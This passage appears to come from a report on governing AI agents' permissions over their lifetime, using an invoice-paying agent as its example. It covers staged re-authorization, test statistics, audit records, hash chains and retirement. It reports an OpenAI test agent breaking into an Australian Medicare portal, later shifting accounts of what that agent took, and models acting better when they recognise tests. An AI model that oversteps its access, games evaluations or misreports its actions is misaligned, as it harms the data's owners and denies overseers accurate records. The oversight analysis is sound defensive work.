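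Qin and colleagues argue that the problem no longer grows with the agent's ability, because the checker doesn't learn. That holds if the checker is sound. A checker that has only withstood 32 known attacks may have gaps that only a more capable model can find, so a company should attack the checker again whenever it adopts such a model.

Qin and colleagues have a stake in the idea because they built AEROS, the research system they use as their working example. They disclose this, and say that the tracer in the tests is separate from AEROS. They know of no demonstration in which one agent goes through the full cycle of learning, updates and transfers.

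It isn't entirely clear what the scheme would require in month three. *Governable Individuals* requires the owner's signature for a new model supplier but lets trial updates go ahead under the existing contract. The companion report deliberately leaves the weights out of the hash. A new version from the same supplier could therefore keep all 12 permissions without anyone signing. The finance manager can avoid this by naming the approved model versions in the contract, so that adding a version counts as widening the contract.

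Even then, she needs evidence that the new model uses its existing permissions well, because it could pay €4,150 for a €1,450 invoice and still be within the contract.

### What a rollback leaves behind

If the new model performs badly, going back to the old one may not restore the old behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a persistent agent into five layers that can change: the original training, later training in how to behave, the agent's written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. People can easily read and reverse a change to the description. Changes to memory are harder to interpret, and changes to weights are harder still.

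Tallam scores how difficult each layer is to govern:

difficulty = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

With his illustrative values, the written description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. These scores are not measurements, but they show why a company that reviews only the agent's instructions may miss more important changes to its memory or weights.

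He tested the idea with GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's description first told it to be careful and then to be decisive, and it built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the memories. Another model scored how decisive the answers were on five tasks, one of which involved a suspicious payment. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so the share of the change that remained was:

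(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

In a second experiment, Tallam compared the wording and meaning of answers from two companies' models without using an AI judge. Much of the change again remained after he restored the description. But the added memories were general technical questions and answers, and he did not test restoring the description and clearing the memory together. He accepts that any extra text in the context might have had the same effect.

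This is thin evidence for the figure of 0.68, but the precaution it suggests is easy to take. Before the new model starts, the platform should save the agent's notes and configuration. If the finance manager returns to the old model, she should restore those too, after adding records of payments made in the meantime so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

### Carry over, suspend or stage

The simplest policy is to let the new model keep all 12 permissions. Payments continue, and if the new model is better, the company benefits immediately. OpenAI's workplace results for Astra show that delaying the switch can mean keeping a less reliable model. But under this policy the finance manager would be relying on the old model's record, with €20,000 a day at risk from the start.

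Suspending every permission prevents new mistakes but stops the work. If each invoice took staff five minutes, the day's 400 invoices would take more than 33 hours. The manager also couldn't see whether the new model could do the job, so she would eventually have to restore its permissions with little more evidence than she had before. Full suspension makes more sense when she suspects an attack or doesn't know which model is running.

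Staged re-authorization gives the new model harmless permissions first and adds others as evidence accumulates. For the invoice agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | Permissions | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read all four sources and prepare payments (5) | The old model or a person submits every payment |
| 2 | Add marking invoices as processed, and submitting and cancelling payments (8) | €500 a payment and €2,000 a day across all new instances |
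| 3 | Add closing purchase orders and emailing vendors (10) | The normal €20,000 cap, shared with any old instances |
| 4 | Add editing the vendor register and starting sub-agents (12) | A person approves every change to bank details |

During stages 1 and 2, most of the 40 instances would keep the old model. Engineers call this a canary release. Qin and colleagues note that a canary release puts two models under one name, so the platform has to label each request with its model version. Otherwise, instances running the new model could use the old model's higher limits.

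The company can enforce these limits by adding a condition on the model version to the invoice processor role. If each token covers a single invoice, the company has little access to withdraw, because any remaining tokens expire soon after the old model's last task. But the rule for issuing those tokens will also apply to the new model unless the rule specifies a model version.

Staging fails if the supplier replaces the model everywhere without warning, because no old instances remain to do the work. People would then have to submit payments during the first stage, which is another reason to negotiate an overlap period.

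### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the new model processes 300 test invoices without breaking a rule. If its true violation rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 runs the limit is about 1%. This doesn't mean that the model breaks a rule 1% of the time. It means that a model with a rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. At 400 invoices a day, even a 1% rate would produce four violations every day:

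| Runs without a violation | Upper limit on the rate | Violations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 38 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.04 |

One violation in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the manager would need about 475 runs in total, with no more violations, to bring it back to 1%.

Finding rare faults this way takes many tasks. Socket relays figures that work out to about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. At those rates, Astra would complete 300 independent tasks without a flag 83% of the time and Sol 67% of the time. Both would probably pass, and the test would do little to show which was safer.

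A well-chosen scenario can reveal a problem much faster. At the 29.2% rate AISI found, nine independent runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one supply-chain attack. The finance manager should therefore test both a large sample of ordinary invoices and situations that could lead the agent to exceed its permissions, such as an urgent payment with a missing delivery record. Tests on ordinary invoices provide little evidence of how the model will respond to an attacker who chooses the most misleading invoice available.

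Repeating the same invoices adds less information than it seems to. In Tallam's second experiment, 30 results for each model and measure were worth only 18 to 27 independent ones, because some came from the same random setting. The usual correction divides the number of runs by:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of runs in each group and r is the correlation within a group. If the manager tested 30 invoices ten times each and r was 0.5, her 300 runs would count as about 55 independent runs, and the upper limit would be about 5% instead of 1%.

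The model may also behave better when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Stage 1 reduces the problem because the new model prepares payments for real invoices. At 400 invoices a day, this stage would take about a week to reach 3,000. The model could still recognise the test by noticing that it lacks permission to submit payments. The low cap in stage 2 limits the financial loss from anything stage 1 missed.

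### Approving changes in advance

The manager can't repeat weeks of tests for every small update, and regulators of other products have faced the same difficulty. In the United States, the maker of a medical device with AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each one. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

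The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction with the term "substantial modification", which means a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

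An invoice agent is not a medical device and would probably not count as high-risk under the EU Act, so neither rule would normally apply to it. The finance manager can still borrow the method and decide in month one which changes will need which tests:

| Change | Re-authorization |
|---|---|
| Correction to the agent's code that affects neither its tools nor its permissions | Ordinary software tests |
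| New version from the same supplier, announced in advance | The four stages |
| New supplier, or a model that the company has fine-tuned | The four stages, new attacks on the checker and the manager's signature |
| Unannounced or unidentified model | No payments until somebody identifies it |
| New permission or higher cap | The manager's signature, even if the model is unchanged |

Qin and colleagues suggest something similar, with a lighter signature for routine changes inside limits that the owner has already approved.

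A device maker usually controls its own updates and can describe them precisely, but the manufacturer in this example buys its model from a supplier and may learn only that the next version is "faster and more accurate". Approving every such version in advance would in effect carry the permissions over automatically. The manager can't specify what the supplier will change, so her plan has to specify the tests that a new version must pass.

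## Auditing permissions over a system's lifetime

A plan for approving changes is only useful if somebody can later check whether the company followed it. Suppose an outside auditor asks in month six about the €4,150 payment for invoice 2207, which a sub-agent of instance 7 submitted at 10:04 one morning in month three. She wants to know what the sub-agent was allowed to do then, what it did, and who had approved it.

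As Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an agent's configuration can show what it could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. If the finance manager gave approvals through the authorization server, they are in that server's own log, not in the configuration or the run record.

An AI system's current permissions may also differ from those it had when it acted. If the manager raised the daily cap from €20,000 to €50,000 in month five, an auditor who read only the current grant would not notice that €30,000 of payments on one day in month three exceeded the cap at the time. The authorization server therefore has to keep every old version of a grant, with the times when it started and stopped applying.

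### The record of one payment

For the payment of invoice 2207, a complete record might contain the following:

| Field | Entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | invoice-agent/7/payer | What it did: the auditor can't tell which copy paid, or which emails that copy had read. |
| Configuration | invoice configuration, version 14 | What was permitted: she can't tell whether the copy had the instructions and tools that the manager approved. |
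| Model version | the version name that the supplier reported | What was permitted: she can't tell whether the model was on the approved list. |
| Grant and its version | grant-0381, version 2 | What was permitted: she can't tell which cap and restrictions applied. |
| Owner | the finance manager | Who approved it: she doesn't know who had to answer for the agent at the time. |
| Delegation chain | manager, instance 7, payer | Who approved it: she can't trace the sub-agent's authority back to a person. |
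| Operation | submit €4,150 to vendor 118 for invoice 2207 | What it did: she can't compare the payment with the invoice. |
| Outcome | confirmed by the payment system | What it did: she can't tell whether any money left the account. |

Each record also needs a time, because the auditor has to match it to the version of the grant in force.

The operation field is easy to get wrong. AIMS, the draft standard for agent identity, has become a working-group draft since Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it. It now requires seven fields in every audit record. Yue Zhao and colleagues point out that these include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A record that met only this minimum could contain "submit payment" without the amount or the account. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, does ask developers to log such details.

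### Claims that an auditor can check

Companies tend to make broad claims about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Yue Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only when it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

In an invented example, a firm's agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant for each email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The grant must name the recipient and the file. An auditor checks the emails from March against three logs, which the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway write separately.

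- For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the file, and the approval came three seconds before the agent's own record of sending. This email complied.
- For another, the agent logged that a user had clicked "confirm" in its chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the authorization server has no grant for it. If the server's log is complete, this one email is enough to contradict the claim about March.
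- For a third, the agent's record names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. The auditor can't decide either way.

The audit deliberately requires more evidence to support a claim than to disprove it. One violation disproves the claim that every email complied, but supporting it requires evidence that the logs captured every email and that each one complied. A missing record counts as neither a pass nor a failure, so reporting "no violations found" from incomplete logs is not enough to support the claim.

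Suppose a company uses an invoice agent and requires its finance manager to approve every change to a vendor's bank details. If she types "fine, go ahead" into a chat, the agent's log records a message under her account, but not whether she saw the vendor's new account number or whether anyone turned her answer into a permission. To audit this rule, the company could compare the vendor register's own history of changes with grants that name the vendor and the new account. Even then, no log would show what she understood when she approved the changes.

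### What a chain of hashes proves

An auditor also has to know that nobody has altered the records. In an append-only log, programs can add records but can't change or delete earlier ones. Designers often make alterations detectable with a hash chain, in which each record includes a fingerprint of the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' tool calls, computes it roughly like this:

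hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, recordₙ)

H is the hash function, n is the record's position in the log, and hₙ₋₁ is the previous record's hash. Suppose record 212 shows the €4,150 payment and somebody changes the amount to €1,450. The stored h₂₁₂ then no longer matches the record. If the person also replaces h₂₁₂, then h₂₁₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

The technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping, and notes that Certificate Transparency, a public record of website security certificates, uses a related design across the internet.

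Hash-chained logs sold as "tamper-proof" can still be altered without detection. An administrator who controls the whole log can change record 212 and recompute every later hash. *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens agents that design genetic sequences, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If somebody deletes the last 50 of 400 records, the remaining 350 still pass every check.

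The usual remedy is to send the latest hash and the number of records to someone outside the administrator's control. Several designs publish the hash on a blockchain, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges that other time-stamping services can do a similar job under different assumptions about whom to trust. An hourly email to the manufacturer's auditor would probably be enough, although an administrator could still rewrite the records made since the last email.

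None of this reveals an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, guarantees only the integrity of the records that reach it. To find missing payments, the auditor has to compare the log with a separate source, such as the bank statement, in both directions. If the log has 400 payments and the statement has 402, at least two payments went unrecorded, even if the chain is intact.

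| Problem | Hash chain alone | Latest hash and count held outside | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits one record | Detects it | Detects it | Detects a changed amount or payee |
| An administrator rewrites the chain | Misses it | Detects changes to records made before the last copy | Detects a changed amount or payee |
| Somebody deletes the latest records | Misses it | Detects it if the last copy covered them | Detects missing payments |
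| A payment never reached the log | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The agent recorded a false reason for paying | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row is a good reason to have the payment system, rather than the agent, write the most important records. Yue Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that nobody can support a claim such as "we log every external action" from the agent's log alone, because an action may have bypassed the log.

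### Registration, owners and expiry dates

An audit can't cover an agent that nobody knows about. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human one. These identities belong to ordinary programs as well as agents. Several companies sell software that finds such accounts and assigns policies to them. Otsuka and colleagues say these tools make accounts visible but assume that a trustworthy identity already exists. The sellers benefit from alarming statistics, so a company should count its own accounts before relying on a survey.

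A useful register entry for the invoice agent would list its purpose, owner, deputy owner, configuration, approved model versions and role, along with where its memory is stored and when its grant expires. The 40 instances don't each need an entry, because they are too short-lived to review individually and the platform can link each one to the agent's entry when it starts.

If an agent's permissions have no expiry date, it keeps them until somebody objects, which may never happen if everybody forgets about them. An expiry date is safer because the permissions lapse unless the owner renews them, but this could stop payments while she is on holiday. The platform can warn her and her deputy a month ahead, and at expiry it can withdraw permission to submit payments while letting the agent continue to prepare them.

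A renewal should be a new decision. If the manager sees only a button marked "renew all", she'll probably press it. A better form would show her the 12 permissions, how often the agent used each one, what has changed since the last review, and any requests the payment system refused.

### Permissions that nobody uses

Permissions build up because people complain about missing ones but rarely notice extra ones, and an administrator who removes an extra permission risks breaking something.

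In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of several cloud services, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs for building and testing software), which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

The two figures aren't comparable because the first counts permissions and the second counts workflows. In the second, a workflow with one unnecessary permission presumably counts the same as one with fifty. The first also comes from a vendor, which may sell a remedy for the problem it measured. Both figures support the claim that excess access is normal, but neither covers AI agents.

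Parkinson and colleagues also describe how an agent can end up with far more access than it uses. A coding agent connected to GitHub with a common type of broad access token can use about 40 tools in every repository (collection of code) that its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, which is about 5% of the agent's tools and a much smaller share of its access if the user has many repositories.

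A review can compare the permissions granted with those used. Suppose the invoice agent's log for 60 working days includes these totals:

| Permission | Uses | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a payment | 24,000 | Keep it |
| Start a sub-agent | 600 | Keep it, and check what the sub-agents received |
| Edit the vendor register | 3 | Remove it and let a person make the changes |
| Cancel a payment | 0 | Keep it, because a duplicate payment may need stopping |

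Automatic removal of unused permissions would get the last two rows wrong. It would take away the permission to cancel, which nobody has needed yet, and leave the permission to change bank details. Counting uses helps a reviewer choose which permissions to ask about, but she still has to consider how much harm each could do.

The share of permissions used also depends on how the reviewer counts them. If the agent used every permission except cancelling, it used 11 of 12, or 92%. If the vendor register has 2,000 vendors and the reviewer counts permission to edit each one separately, the agent used three of 2,000, or 0.15%. Counting by instance would also mislead, since an instance that lasts an hour may never need to close a purchase order. It makes more sense to add up use across everything that shares the role, then separate the totals by model version.

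### When the owner leaves

Suppose the finance manager resigns in month eight and the personnel office closes her account. If the agent acts on authority she delegated, its chain of delegation now starts with a former employee, and payments should stop. If the permissions belong to the invoice processor role, the agent keeps working with nobody accountable for it. The second outcome is more convenient but more dangerous, because without a disruption nobody notices that the agent lacks an accountable person.

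The company can prevent this by linking the register to its personnel records. When an owner gives notice, the platform prompts her deputy or manager to name a successor, who has to accept the agent and review its grant. If nobody accepts by her last day, the agent loses its permissions to move money.

The transfer shouldn't alter old records. The former manager approved the payments of month three, so the log should still show her name for them. If the register stores only the current owner, an auditor in month twelve might hold her successor responsible for a decision he never made.

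### Retiring an agent

Shutting down the 40 instances doesn't retire the invoice agent, because the platform can start 40 more. The company could proceed in this order:

1. Stop giving the agent new invoices, and let it finish or hand over the payments in progress.
2. Remove the registration that lets new instances obtain the name "invoice-agent".
3. Withdraw the grant, then revoke the remaining tokens, including those that sub-agents hold.
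4. Delete the agent's API keys from the vault, and ask outside services to cancel them.
5. Stop the instances and delete saved states that could restart them.
6. Delete or archive the agent's memory, with any passwords removed.
7. Keep the audit records, and mark the register entry as retired.

If the agent may be under an attacker's control, the third step comes first and a person deals with the unfinished payments.

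When an agent is retired, its memory needs a separate decision because it may contain bank details and another agent could inherit it. A new purchasing agent might benefit from notes about which vendors deliver late, but it could also pick up an instruction that an attacker planted a year earlier. After the retirement, an administrator should try to log in as the old agent and set an alert for any request made under its name. Such a request would probably mean that somebody failed to shut down a copy or revoke a key.

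### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows that keeping records doesn't help much if nobody examines them. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to use published statistics to answer research questions, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions.

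Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, run by the agency Services Australia.

| Australian date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
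| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours later. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. |

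OpenAI thus took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. It found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to review earlier runs. Services Australia had logs too, and its staff used them in September to check OpenAI's account of the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

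OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites in ways they weren't authorised to. The agent had found a way to make the server of a Services Australia portal run its commands without an account or password. An access review at the agency, however thorough, would have missed this because there was no grant or login to review.

At the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. According to IT-Online, OpenAI considers it unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, since that depends on the agency's policies. A server would accept a valid key whether or not anyone had meant to publish it. Settling the question would require a register that recorded the key's purpose and owner.

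The account of what the agent did changed. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Eight days later, a briefing for the minister repeated this. By the end of September, OpenAI's own list of what the agent had retrieved from Services Australia included credentials. Further investigation may explain the change, but officials had by then rated the incident "low impact" based on an unfinished audit. OpenAI says that nobody's medical records were accessed.

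Nobody seems to have approved the access itself. Someone at OpenAI presumably approved running the model without its full safeguards and with a route to the internet, but published accounts don't identify that person or the limits they set.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the monitoring let the company alert New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours. OpenAI is also conducting its own review of its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Anthropic told the same hearing that its own review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar Australian case.

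On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. But the recommendation only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which adds that the government didn't release the review's findings. A duty to report would shorten the four weeks between discovery and notification, but not the eight weeks before OpenAI discovered the incident.

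### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep such records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

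The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery.

Article 12 covers permissions only indirectly. As Yue Zhao and colleagues observe, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could log every output of a high-risk system and still have no history of the permissions granted to it, and the article doesn't require anyone to review unused access. The invoice agent would probably fall outside these rules. Keeping logs for six months would also be too short for auditing the agent, since an auditor in month twelve could no longer examine a payment from month three.

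From 2028, the US state of Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The requirement doesn't cover those companies' customers, so it wouldn't lead anyone to check the manufacturer's 12 permissions.

### Privacy and the cost of keeping logs

A log detailed enough to explain a fraudulent payment contains bank details, employees' names and the text of vendors' emails. Anyone who steals it gets much of what the access controls were protecting. The log therefore needs its own short list of readers, which should exclude the invoice agent.

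Storage is a smaller problem for most companies. If each of 400 daily invoices produced 15 one-kilobyte records, the manufacturer would store about 1.5 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. Keeping the agent's full context as well, at perhaps one megabyte an invoice, would bring the total to about 100 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store. Reading all the stored data can be expensive, though. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors.

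*aiAuthZ* can delete old content without invalidating its unalterable log. It encrypts the content of each request and puts only a fingerprint of that content in the hash chain. After the retention period, the software deletes the encrypted content and records the deletion. The chain still verifies, and an auditor can see that a decision was made and what it was. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts content by default, and lets a company disclose a single event to an investigator without revealing the rest.

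Bank account numbers have a predictable format, so someone with the fingerprint of one could try likely numbers until one matched. Adding a random value to the content before computing the fingerprint, and deleting that value along with the content, prevents this.

The manufacturer could then keep the eight fields for several years, with the vendor's number in place of bank details, and the full emails for a much shorter time, which should still be at least as long as a fraud usually takes to surface. If a vendor with 60-day payment terms complains in month five that nobody paid an invoice from month three, the fields will show that instance 12 submitted the payment. The bank statement will show that the money went to a different account, but only the email will show who asked for the change of account.
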